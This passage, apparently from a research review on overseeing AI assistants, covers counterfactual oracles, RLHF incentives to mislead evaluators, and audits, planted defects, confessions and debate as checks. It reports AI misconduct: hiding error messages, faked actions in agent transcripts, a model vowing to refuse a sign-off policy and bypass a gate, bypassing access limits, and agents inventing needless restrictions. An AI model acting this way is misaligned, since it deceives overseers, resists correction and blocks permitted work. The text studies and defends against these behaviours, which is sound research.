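| Counterfactual oracle, answer hidden | No | Yes |

The oracle has an incentive to influence the world only when people don't read its answer, and in that case it has no way to act on the incentive.

The diagram is reassuring only if it includes every arrow. If an employee reads the hidden answers, the missing arrow has to be added back. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the system hides the first one's answer. The first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

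In a small experiment, a counterfactual oracle was trained to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast for a company, that company earned between 0 and 25. If people saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and people saw a forecast of 6, it earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

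The oracle, a simple neural network, learned only from the hidden forecasts. Its error on these fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because it was predicting what the companies would have earned if nobody had seen the forecasts. The experiment shows that an oracle can learn from hidden answers alone. Because this network could not manipulate people, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the design would restrain a system that could.

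The method is also harder to apply to proposals than to forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden. Similarly, to score an assistant's claim that a restart will fix the checkout page, the company would sometimes have to restart the server without reading the claim.

### A forecast of the wrong world

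Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle "describes the wrong world", because the oracle's answer assumes that nobody reads it, and this is false once someone does. In the experiment, if an investor read the forecast of 6, the company would earn 7.8. The only forecast that would still be correct after being read was 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

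The objection is much weaker for warnings. If the oracle says that the supplier will probably fail unless someone intervenes, the manager can pay her invoices early and keep it in business. She needed to know what would happen without the warning, even though it never happened. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the similar point that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its warnings to keep the harm from happening.

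For other questions, Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, *C*, instead of a single number. Readers may act on the whole set or on any part of it, *C*′. The set must satisfy

*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C* },

which means that it contains exactly the probabilities that could result from people acting on some part of it. However people narrow the answer down, what happens still falls within it. Heitzig proves that such sets always exist and that one of them lies inside all the others. If the oracle must report this smallest set, it has no choice to make.

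Suppose the supplier has a 40% chance of failing if the oracle gives no forecast. If people acted on a forecast of 40%, the chance would fall to about 36%. If they acted on 36%, it would fall to about 30%, and so on towards 10%. If the oracle must answer with an unbroken range, and people don't react more extremely to a range than to the numbers inside it, the oracle reports 10% to 40%. If the chance without a forecast were 70%, the numbers would instead climb towards 90%, and the oracle would report 70% to 90%.

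A range of 10% to 40% leaves out 90%, which would also be a consistent forecast. Heitzig offers another version that includes every consistent forecast, but here its range would be 10% to 90%, which would give the manager very little information. Someone still has to choose between the two versions, but a person can do this before the oracle answers any questions.

The proposal is also purely mathematical so far. The oracle would have to estimate how people would react to many possible answers, but it could check its estimate only for the answer it published.

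### Leaving the choice to explicit rules

Heitzig presents the set as a possible addition to Scientist AI, Bengio's design for an AI without goals. He also cites *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio co-wrote as an overview of the design, among works that suggest asking only counterfactual questions. But the overview's training questions are about the probability of an event "if you were to output q", for different values of *q*. It doesn't suggest asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. People might well read *q*, so the objection about the wrong world does not apply.

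The current version, which Bengio and colleagues set out in their July 2026 paper, separates predicting from choosing what to publish. A "Predictor" estimates the effect of publishing each possible forecast. It learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers never reward it for the effects of its published forecasts. They may use any effects they later observe as data for a new training run.

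A separate program, the "Scaffold", looks for a consistent forecast to publish. If there are several, it must choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit, and the rules may favour the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can publish the forecast that is closest to consistent. It can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

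In the supplier example, a rule against harm would select the 10% forecast. This is still a choice of outcome, but people can see the rule and argue about it. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that is least definite about the future. Heitzig's smallest set is one way to make that idea precise.

The main uncertainty is whether anyone can train such a Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to their "if you were to output q" questions is an open problem. The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues also assumes that, among predictors of similar accuracy, training does not make dangerous ones much more common than they were before. They argue that this assumption probably holds, since nothing in training directly rewards harmful influence, but they have not tested it on a trained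 system. Their symmetry condition, which is meant to keep training neutral about consequences, does not rule out all influence. In the example of the rising and falling number, a predictor that satisfied the condition could not push the number towards +10 from both sides, but it could still pull it towards zero.

### When self-fulfilling forecasts earn trust

A self-fulfilling forecast can increase a system's autonomy immediately. If forecasts of 90% and 10% would both be consistent, and the oracle publishes 90% when the manager doesn't know about the 10% forecast, the oracle has determined what happens to the supplier without an informed human decision. The manager makes that decision if she knows about both forecasts and chooses which to publish.

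Autonomy can grow further if people treat forecasts that came true as evidence of skill. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing and predicts that every struggling supplier will fail. One in five would fail anyway. If a share *t* of customers act on the forecast, the chance of failure rises to

0.2 + 0.8*t*.

At first no customers act on the forecasts, and 20% of them come true. Suppose the share of customers who act on each new round of forecasts equals the success rate of the previous round. The success rate then rises to 36%, 49%, 59% and 67%, although the forecaster has learned nothing. The forecaster gains real authority as more customers follow it, and a company impressed by its record might let it cancel orders without asking.

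The numbers are invented, and real customers would probably notice that the forecaster never predicts survival. But the example shows how trust and apparent accuracy can reinforce each other. The same process can also reduce trust in a useful oracle. If the manager heeds a warning and saves the supplier, the warning appears in the record as a mistake, and she may trust the next one less.

In other cases, a forecast distorts the outcome without giving the system more autonomy. In the experiment with 26 companies, publishing a forecast changed profits, but the oracle received no reward for this and could not control how much people trusted it. If only one forecast is consistent and the oracle must report it, people's reactions may change what happens, but the oracle cannot choose between outcomes.

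Most of the server assistant's forecasts probably do little to make themselves true, since predicting that a disk will be full by Friday does not fill it. But if the assistant predicts that an old server will soon fail, the engineer may stop maintaining it, and its failure will then look like evidence of the assistant's good judgement. The risk is greater for forecasts about what people will do. To test for this, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests telling a model that researchers will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The researchers would then tell the model that they will ignore its answer, and ask again. If it predicts simpler experiments when told that they will follow its answer, it may be favouring futures that are easier to predict.

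## Whether training and model dispositions push systems through these routes

An assistant can frame a proposal badly, leave out a test result or publish the gloomier of two consistent forecasts by accident. But accidents should sometimes lose it an approval as well as win one. The routes are more dangerous if training or the models' existing dispositions steer systems along them. One such disposition could be a readiness to argue for freedom that someone has given them.

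### Rewarding approval and rewarding correct work

Developers commonly shape language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In a simple version:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. People compare the answers and pick the ones they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
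4. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher.

The standard mathematical model assumes that people usually pick the better answer but sometimes make mistakes. If two answers are worth G₁ and G₂, a person picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(G₁ − G₂)).

An answer that is better by 1 wins 73% of the time, so a developer who sees an answer win 73% of the time can infer that it is better by 1. With enough comparisons, the developer can learn how much better each answer is than any other.

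This works only if people can tell how good the answers are. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three kinds of reward: whether the work is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is, and an automatic score that approximates that person's judgment. Training raises the automatic score. If a restart visibly speeds up the checkout page, all three will probably agree. But if the restart also loses a few orders and nobody counts them, the engineer's approval and the automatic score may both be high even though the work is bad.

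### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what RLHF does when evaluators see only part of what happened, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. An evaluator who sees only a log, for example, has to guess what happened, and she judges the work by the value she expects it to have. Training then favours the system whose work looks best to her on average.

The evaluator's overestimation error is how much better a piece of work looks to her than it is, or zero if it doesn't look better. Lang and colleagues say a system shows "deceptive inflation" relative to a reference system if its work looks better to her on average and her average overestimation error is also larger. The definition does not require the system to intend anything.

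In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. The server assistant could do the same with repairs. Suppose it tries them out on a copy of the shop, and half of them work. A working repair is worth 10. A failed one is worth −10 if the log shows the error and −15 if the assistant hides it, because nobody starts looking for another fix. The engineer sees only the log, and she thinks a repair has an 80% chance of having worked if its log shows no errors. She therefore values such a repair at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5.

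| What happened | What it is worth | What it looks worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| The repair worked | 10 | 5 |
| It failed, and the log shows the error | −10 | −10 |
| It failed, and the assistant hid the error | −15 | 5 |

An assistant that shows its errors is worth 0 on average, but the engineer judges it to be worth −2.5. One that hides them is worth −2.5, but the engineer judges it to be worth 5. Hiding errors also raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 10. If the developer trains the assistant on the engineer's judgements, it will learn to hide errors.

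Making her more suspicious would not easily solve this. Hiding an error would stop benefiting the system only if she believed a clean log had less than a 20% chance of meaning success, and she would then badly undervalue every repair that worked. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if she knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call this unrealistic.

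Lang and colleagues also prove that this kind of training can go wrong in only two ways. The difference between how good a system's work looks and how good it is equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. A system that looks better than the best possible system, but is really worse, must have a bigger difference, so it must raise the overestimation error, lower the underestimation error, or both. Lowering the underestimation error can be wasteful. They call the wasteful version "overjustification", and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Similarly, an assistant that attached forty pages of logs to prove that each restart had worked would leave the engineer less time to check anything else.

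The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator whose mistakes follow a simple formula. It also assumes that what she sees depends only on what happened, and not on what the system tells her. This understates the server assistant's influence over what she sees, because it writes its own reports. Lang and colleagues tried to repair the training by accounting for what the evaluator could see. This produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, although they attributed one of those three results to luck.

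### An experiment that has not held up well

For a while, the experiment by Wen and colleagues was the most direct evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators, who earned more for judging correctly, had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program.

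The main measure was the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct. Wen and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, to keep the comparison fair.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs judged correct before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted human judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
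| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases were about 24 points for questions and 18 for programs, while the models barely improved at the tasks. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so the increases were not due to laziness. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote and had code that was harder to read.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported major bugs in the experiment's code. In the question-answering task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which usually did not contain the answer, so it could learn little except how to persuade.

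Of the three experiments, Chandna and colleagues corrected the one that used chatbot users' preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read that much, and asked it to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose to over 70%, and they found no sign that it was gaining reward at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, where cut-off problem descriptions affected about a third of cases. They would be somewhat surprised if the cut-offs explained most of the effect there. Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators often have no time to check a long document.

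The figures of 24 and 18 points are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does. The general argument still holds, because it needs only a gap between what evaluators approve and what is correct, and Chandna and colleagues accept that such gaps give models an incentive to mislead. But they found that training made a model more correct when it could do the task and the reward could detect correct work. The pressure on the server assistant to mislead should therefore be weakest on repairs that it does well and the engineer can easily check, and strongest where it has little chance of finding the real fault and nobody will discover the failure.

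### Habits that come along with quality

Training on approval can also strengthen a habit that evaluators don't like, if the habit tends to appear in good answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately trained a model so that, when a request contained the words "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned AI, and the rest were poor and didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers in place of human evaluators. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time. Yet training on its rankings raised the share of all answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. When people compared the answers, they also mostly chose those with the habit.

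This happens because a comparison records which answer was better but not why. Picking the best of several answers has a similar effect. If 45% of answers have the habit and those answers are always better than the rest, the better of two answers has the habit 1 − 0.55² ≈ 70% of the time, and the best of four has it 91% of the time. In a version of the experiment that started at 45%, Hahm and colleagues measured 65% and 82%.

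They repeated this with nine other habits, including promoting Nike, claiming that one gender is superior, trying to preserve itself and asking for more resources, and all nine became more common. If the server assistant's clearest reports also happened to suggest that it could handle such repairs alone, engineers who chose reports for their clarity would be training it to ask for wider permission.

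However, Hahm and colleagues built the link between habit and quality into the model, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in ordinary training. The effect depends heavily on the strength of the link. Picking the best of 16 answers raised the habit's frequency from 11% to 33% when answers with the habit were only slightly better, and did not raise it when they were no better. The effect was also weaker in models without the link. Training on the biased comparisons raised the habit's frequency from 10% to 21% in one such model and from 11% to 15% in another. The experiment is good evidence that preference training can amplify a wish for resources or survival, but it does not show that models have such a wish to begin with.

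### Tired approvals as training data

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that approval fatigue could affect training. For example, a tired engineer approves a proposal because the summary reads well. The developer counts her approval as a success, so the next version of the assistant writes smoother and more confident summaries. These are easier to skim, so she checks even less. They report no experiment that tests this hypothesis.

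In Anthropic's test, testers' refusals of dangerous commands fell from about 17% to 5%, which gives a rough idea of how fatigue could weaken the training signal. If the testers approved every safe command, proposing a safe command instead of a dangerous one would raise the chance of approval by about 17 points early in a session, but by only 5 points later. At that later stage, a more confident tone that raised the chance of approval by 6 points would increase reward more than proposing a safe command would.

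The loop occurs only if developers train on such approvals without correcting for fatigue. A developer could break it by also rewarding measured results, or by ignoring approvals that took two seconds. Mitchell and colleagues propose detecting it by tracking whether an agent's style changes as its overseer shows more signs of fatigue.

### How hard models argue to keep their autonomy

Training might also leave a model with a general disposition to hold on to autonomy. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested this on versions of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model. They trained one version only on helpful answers, and two others on a mix of helpful answers and answers revised to fit a "constitution", a written list of principles. One constitution described a virtuous agent with its own judgement and dignity, and the other described a subordinate agent that serves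 human authority.

In the first test, the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, gave the model a job and some freedom or power. For up to ten turns, a second AI model played a colleague who pressed it to give up that freedom or power. A third model scored the first model's resistance from 1 to 10, where 5 to 7 meant it actively argued and 8 or more meant it refused or manoeuvred to keep what it had. In the second test, the model read emails announcing a decision, such as a new rule that a person must approve its actions. The researchers counted how often it acted against the decision, for instance by asking the company to reconsider.

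| | Helpful only | Virtuous | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to oversight in conversation (1–10) | 6.15 | 6.60 | 5.65 |
| Average resistance for all five properties tested | 4.83 | 5.95 | 3.85 |
| Objections to a new approval step | 42.1% | 36.0% | 13.8% |
| Actions against all five kinds of decision | 54.3% | 51.2% | 29.3% |

The differences between the three oversight scores could be due to chance, but those between the averages for all five properties are statistically clear.

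In one conversation, the virtuous model sorted documents for a law firm without a person signing off on each one. A partner suggested adding a sign-off, for the weak reason that a colleague had mentioned it at lunch. The model argued that reviewers agreed with it 99.1% of the time and that human review would slow the work down. When the partner asked whether it would comply if the sign-off became firm policy, it answered "No". It also said it would flag urgent documents to bypass a technical gate. The judge gave the model a score of 9.

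But the system prompt had supplied both the autonomy and most of the arguments for it, including the figure of 99.1% and the claim that human review "does not scale". A model that simply took its instructions seriously might say much the same. The setting also mattered. The helpful-only model objected to a new approval step in 7.5% of runs at one fictional technology company but 68.8% at a railway. The two tests also gave conflicting results on how much autonomy matters to it. In conversation, it defended its freedom from approval more strongly than any of the other four properties, but when it read the emails, it objected to the approval step less often than to any of the other four decisions.

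An objection may also be reasonable. A good employee might warn a railway that an approval step would delay trains, and the scores don't measure whether the model's objection was valid. An open objection from a proposal-only system is also much less worrying than a slanted report, because the engineer can see the objection and reject it. Training a model never to object has its own dangers. In a separate test, the subordinate model authorised actions that a company's own expert had called unlawful or unsafe. It did so in 63% of runs, compared with 8.5% for the virtuous model.

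Other recent experiments suggest that a few words can change whether a model obeys limits on its access. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had to check the free disk space on a server, but a notice denied them access even though their credentials worked. Every agent stopped when the prompt contained no claim of authorisation. When such a claim was added, GPT-4o stopped only 20% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still stopped every time.

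Models can also give themselves too little autonomy. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) describes agents that wrote summaries for whoever continued their work, and added restrictions that nobody had set. Many of these restrictions seem to have come from one vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval." The researchers replaced it with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval. Agents then asked for unnecessary approval in 112 of 1,920 runs, down from 278, and still asked for necessary approval about as often as before. Models that consistently sought more autonomy would be unlikely to invent restrictions on themselves.

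### Telling pursuit, selection and drift apart

A company could test whether an assistant pursues autonomy by varying what is at stake and keeping everything else the same. For example, the assistant might find that a restart fixes the checkout page but loses a few orders. One version of its instructions says that a good approval record will earn it wider permissions, and another says that its permissions will stay the same regardless of its record. The company then counts how often the assistant's report leaves out the lost orders under each version.

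| Observation | Pursuit by the assistant | Selection by training | Drift in the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports omit more when wider permission is at stake | Expected | Not expected, unless training linked the two | Not expected |
| Omissions increase during training on approvals, whatever is at stake | Not necessarily | Expected | Not expected |
| The reports stay the same, but a fresh engineer rejects more bad proposals | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Expected |

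If the assistant omits the lost orders from 20% of reports when its permissions are fixed and from 40% when they are at stake, the company would need about 80 reports of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 of each. The company would also need to test reports with something else at stake, such as a larger maintenance budget, because an assistant that slants those just as much is not seeking autonomy in particular.

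The causes can also combine. Training that rewards approval might produce a system that pursues approval, and tired engineers would make approval easier to get. A system that pursued approval only under certain prompts could still do harm, but rewriting the prompt might be a better remedy than retraining.

So far, the evidence for drift is the most direct, because researchers have observed people approving dangerous requests and reading less carefully over time. Selection is supported by a sound theoretical argument and by demonstrations in which researchers created the conditions for it. The false claims of completeness in OverclaimBench are what we would expect from selection, but the researchers did not trace them to training. The evidence for pursuit is the weakest. Del Pinal and colleagues come closest to testing it, but they measured how models argued about their own position, not whether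 models slanted proposals about something else to improve that position. A company could test its own server assistant for such slanting by changing one sentence of the instructions.

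## Detection methods and what each one misses

Before experimenting on the assistant's instructions, a company would probably try something simpler: picking some of its reports at random and checking them thoroughly. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 reports a year and each has a 2% chance of being distorted. The company audits 5% of them, and its audits never miss a distortion. The chance of catching at least one distorted report is

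1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The audit would therefore probably show that something is wrong, but on average it would catch one distorted report and miss 19. Auditing 15% of the reports instead of 5% would raise the chance of catching at least one from 63% to 95%. Real audits can also miss distortions in the reports they check. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into scientific papers. If the company's audits were no better than that, auditing 5% of the reports would have a 45% chance of catching at least one distorted report, down from 63%.

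Fifty clean audits, like 50 successful changes, rule out only problem rates above about 6%. The company also has to select reports for audit at random, because if it audited only database changes, reports on restarts could get worse without anyone noticing.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) helps estimate how thorough each check should be. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts that contained at most one wrong figure, such as a number for the wrong company. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three look-ups and 100% with nine. The instructions counted each look-up as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Nine look-ups take 27 minutes, so checking everything saves time only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error.

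At those rates, the company could spend 22.5 hours fully checking 50 reports and catch one distorted report on average, or look up one figure in each of 450 reports and catch about three. Light checks of many reports may therefore catch more distorted reports per hour than full checks of a few. However, this result comes from only 25 faulty drafts for each number of look-ups. The reviewer also did well partly because it guessed where errors were likely, which would help less if the assistant's distortions were in places that looked safe.

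### Checks on what the system submits

An auditor can compare the assistant's report with the log of what it did. If the assistant reports ten trials, software can look for ten trials in the log. This exposes overclaims, like the false claims of complete reviews in OverclaimBench, and can reveal results that the assistant left out. In the looser case, it can also show that the assistant did more than the engineer approved. The comparison takes little work and doesn't require anyone to judge what the assistant intended.

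The log cannot show options that the assistant never considered, and it must be genuine to be useful. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked actions. A strictly proposal-only assistant should be unable to fake actions in its log if separate software writes the log.

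A log may also show that the assistant opened a file but not whether it noticed a problem there. To test this, the company can plant a defect that a careful reviewer should report, such as a backup script that saves to a full disk. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues listed every line needed to spot each defect before they ran any agents. They also checked that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it no longer did so once they removed the defect. Agents then reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read every listed line, and 1.8% of the others. Agents that had not read all the lines were therefore about six times as likely to miss the defect, so a miss is good evidence of unread files, though not proof.

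Mitchell and colleagues suggest a variant in which the task is impossible, such as summarising a file the company has deliberately deleted. The only honest answer is that the file is missing. Both kinds of test take work to design, and somebody has to remove the planted defects before they cause harm. They also cover only the faults somebody thought to plant, and a model may behave better if it suspects a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns of its own evaluations that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

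The company can also decide before a test what the report must contain, such as every trial, the number of lost orders and the traffic at the time. A blank then counts against the proposal, and the company can see if a test ran at four in the morning, when traffic is low. This requirement takes almost no effort, but the company still needs to check the report against the log, because an assistant could fill a blank with an invented number.

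A clear rule may also make a model's behaviour more consistent. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to begin some of its replies with "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined which replies should begin that way, the phrase's frequency varied from 0 to 90% across repeated training runs. When the phrase had to appear after one marker and not after another, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

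Admitting failure was one of the inconsistent behaviours. Feng and colleagues trained the same model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded it only for solving them. The share of puzzles it solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. A small difference in how the computer rounded its calculations could change the outcome. If larger commercial models behave similarly, a company cannot assume that a new version of its assistant is as candid as the old one just because its repairs are as good.

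Developers can reward candour directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that works as follows:

1. The model answers a request and receives a reward for the answer in the usual way.
2. It then writes a second output, the "confession", which lists the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about.
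3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Nothing in the confession can raise or lower the reward for the answer.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might not learn to cheat on the confession too. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training then favours fooling the grader. A false confession might also be rewarded half the time, but a true one is easy to write and check, so it should be rewarded more often.

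One test of confessions used a grader that was bad at counting, on tasks that required sentences of particular lengths. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. During training, the grader's verdicts on the answers became less accurate, but the confessions became more accurate even though the same grader scored them. Eventually the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

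On average across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of all cases. If it broke instructions half of the time, that would be about 9% of its failures, but if it did so only 10% of the time, it would be 44%. Most of the missed confessions happened because the model was confused. An assistant that does not know that a restart loses orders cannot confess to it. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer people's questions honestly without mentioning problems that nobody thought to ask about. A list of required contents has the same weakness.

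### Having someone else do the work

None of these checks would reveal that the assistant never proposed rewriting the slow database query. To catch that omission, the company needs someone independent to look at the problem and suggest repairs, preferably before seeing the assistant's proposal. Independent analysts can also repeat a test under noon traffic. If they forecast that a supplier will probably survive, they may show that the assistant's pessimistic forecast was not the only plausible one.

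This check takes the most work because someone has to do the task again. A second AI system would reduce that work, and several recent studies have measured how well AI reviewers find planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors across ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. The quality of the reviewer can matter even more. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best system caught 82% of one kind of error in astrophysics papers, while two reviewers built on open models caught at most 2.3% of all the errors in those papers.

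In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper rather than inserted a mistake. Seven is a small number, but the result makes sense because a reviewer who sees only the report has nothing to compare it with. A second system that reads only the assistant's report is therefore a poor safeguard against selective reporting. It also needs the logs, and ideally a copy of the shop where it can run its own tests.

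Pooling reviewers probably also adds false alarms, which Litvak did not count. In *To Err Is Human*, people examined 316 mistakes that the AI checker had flagged in real papers and rejected 53. An engineer who got false alarms from five reviewers might start ignoring all their warnings.

### One adviser or two opposed ones

A second system could argue against the assistant's proposal in front of the engineer. Researchers have studied this as "debate", in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks one. They usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are in a consultancy whenever they decide whether to accept one model's answer. This includes the engineer when she reads the assistant's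 proposal.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about stories that only the AI advisers could read. The advisers could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotes were real. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive advisers made debates more accurate and consultancies less accurate. Consultancies became less accurate because judges agree with a consultant more often as it gets stronger (*Confirmation bias*, 2025), and half of the consultants in these experiments were arguing for the wrong answer.

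That last detail makes consultancy look worse than it should, since an ordinary assistant is not told to defend a wrong answer half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also let the consultant choose its side, which is much closer to what the server assistant does. The AI judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. People may have the same problem. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own view. Arguments for false claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth.

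Two newer experiments tested human judges without hiding a text from them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy without advice, then accuracy with it.

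| Judges | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| People, hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| AI models, hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People, COVID-19 claims (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People, unfamiliar science (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

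Debate did better in every row, but the 16-point rise in the last one may overstate the benefit. The people who read debates happened to start below 50%, so some of the rise could be a return to the average. They ended about nine points more accurate than people who had a single adviser, but were still wrong 42% of the time. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people read the same debate and the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote.

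Debate has also failed to help under several conditions:

- **The judge already has the same information.** Outside the tasks with a hidden text, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found little or no advantage over letting the AI judge answer alone.
- **The critic is no better than the judge.** Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's score by roughly 7 to 16 points in three pairs. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, and debate made no difference.
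- **The judge does not check the objection.** In those same two pairs, the judges tended to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it.
- **The judge is a weaker AI model.** In one of Carro and colleagues' set-ups, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.
- **The critic can write as much as it likes.** Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics by having it argue with itself before a weaker AI judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. With limits of up to 150 words, the judge stayed accurate for much longer than it did without a critic.

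These conditions suggest a design for the shop that needs fairly few resources. A second system with its own access to the logs writes one short objection to each important proposal, including a fact that the engineer can check. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a longer debate. The objection could counter slanted wording or mention the lost orders. It would not catch problems that both systems overlook, and such shared oversights are more likely if the systems are copies of the same model. It also adds to what a tired engineer has to read.

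### Checks on the overseer

The company also has to know whether the engineer is still examining proposals. The easiest thing to measure is how often she disagrees with the assistant, but a low rate could mean that the assistant is good or that she has stopped looking. Suppose she never refuses a good proposal:

| Out of 1,000 proposals | Good assistant, alert engineer | Poor assistant, tired engineer |
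|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 20 | 200 |
| Share of bad proposals she catches | 90% | 9% |
| Proposals she refuses | 18 | 18 |
| Bad proposals she approves | 2 | 182 |

A reviewer's refusal rate is the share of proposals that are bad multiplied by the share of bad proposals the reviewer catches. Many combinations give the same rate, so the company cannot work out both shares from the refusal rate alone. Outcomes help only where faults become visible, and refused changes have no outcomes to examine.

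The two shares may also fall together. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people searched images for targets. When 2% of the images contained a target, people searched more quickly and found a smaller share of the targets than when 50% did. As the assistant improves, the engineer may therefore get worse at spotting the bad proposals that remain. She would then refuse fewer proposals, both because fewer were bad and because she missed a larger share of those that were.

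Planted errors can measure the share of bad proposals the engineer catches. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes. The system adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted a fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. If the engineer catches 9% of planted errors and refuses 1.8% of real proposals, the company can estimate that 20% of the real proposals are bad, assuming that real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones.

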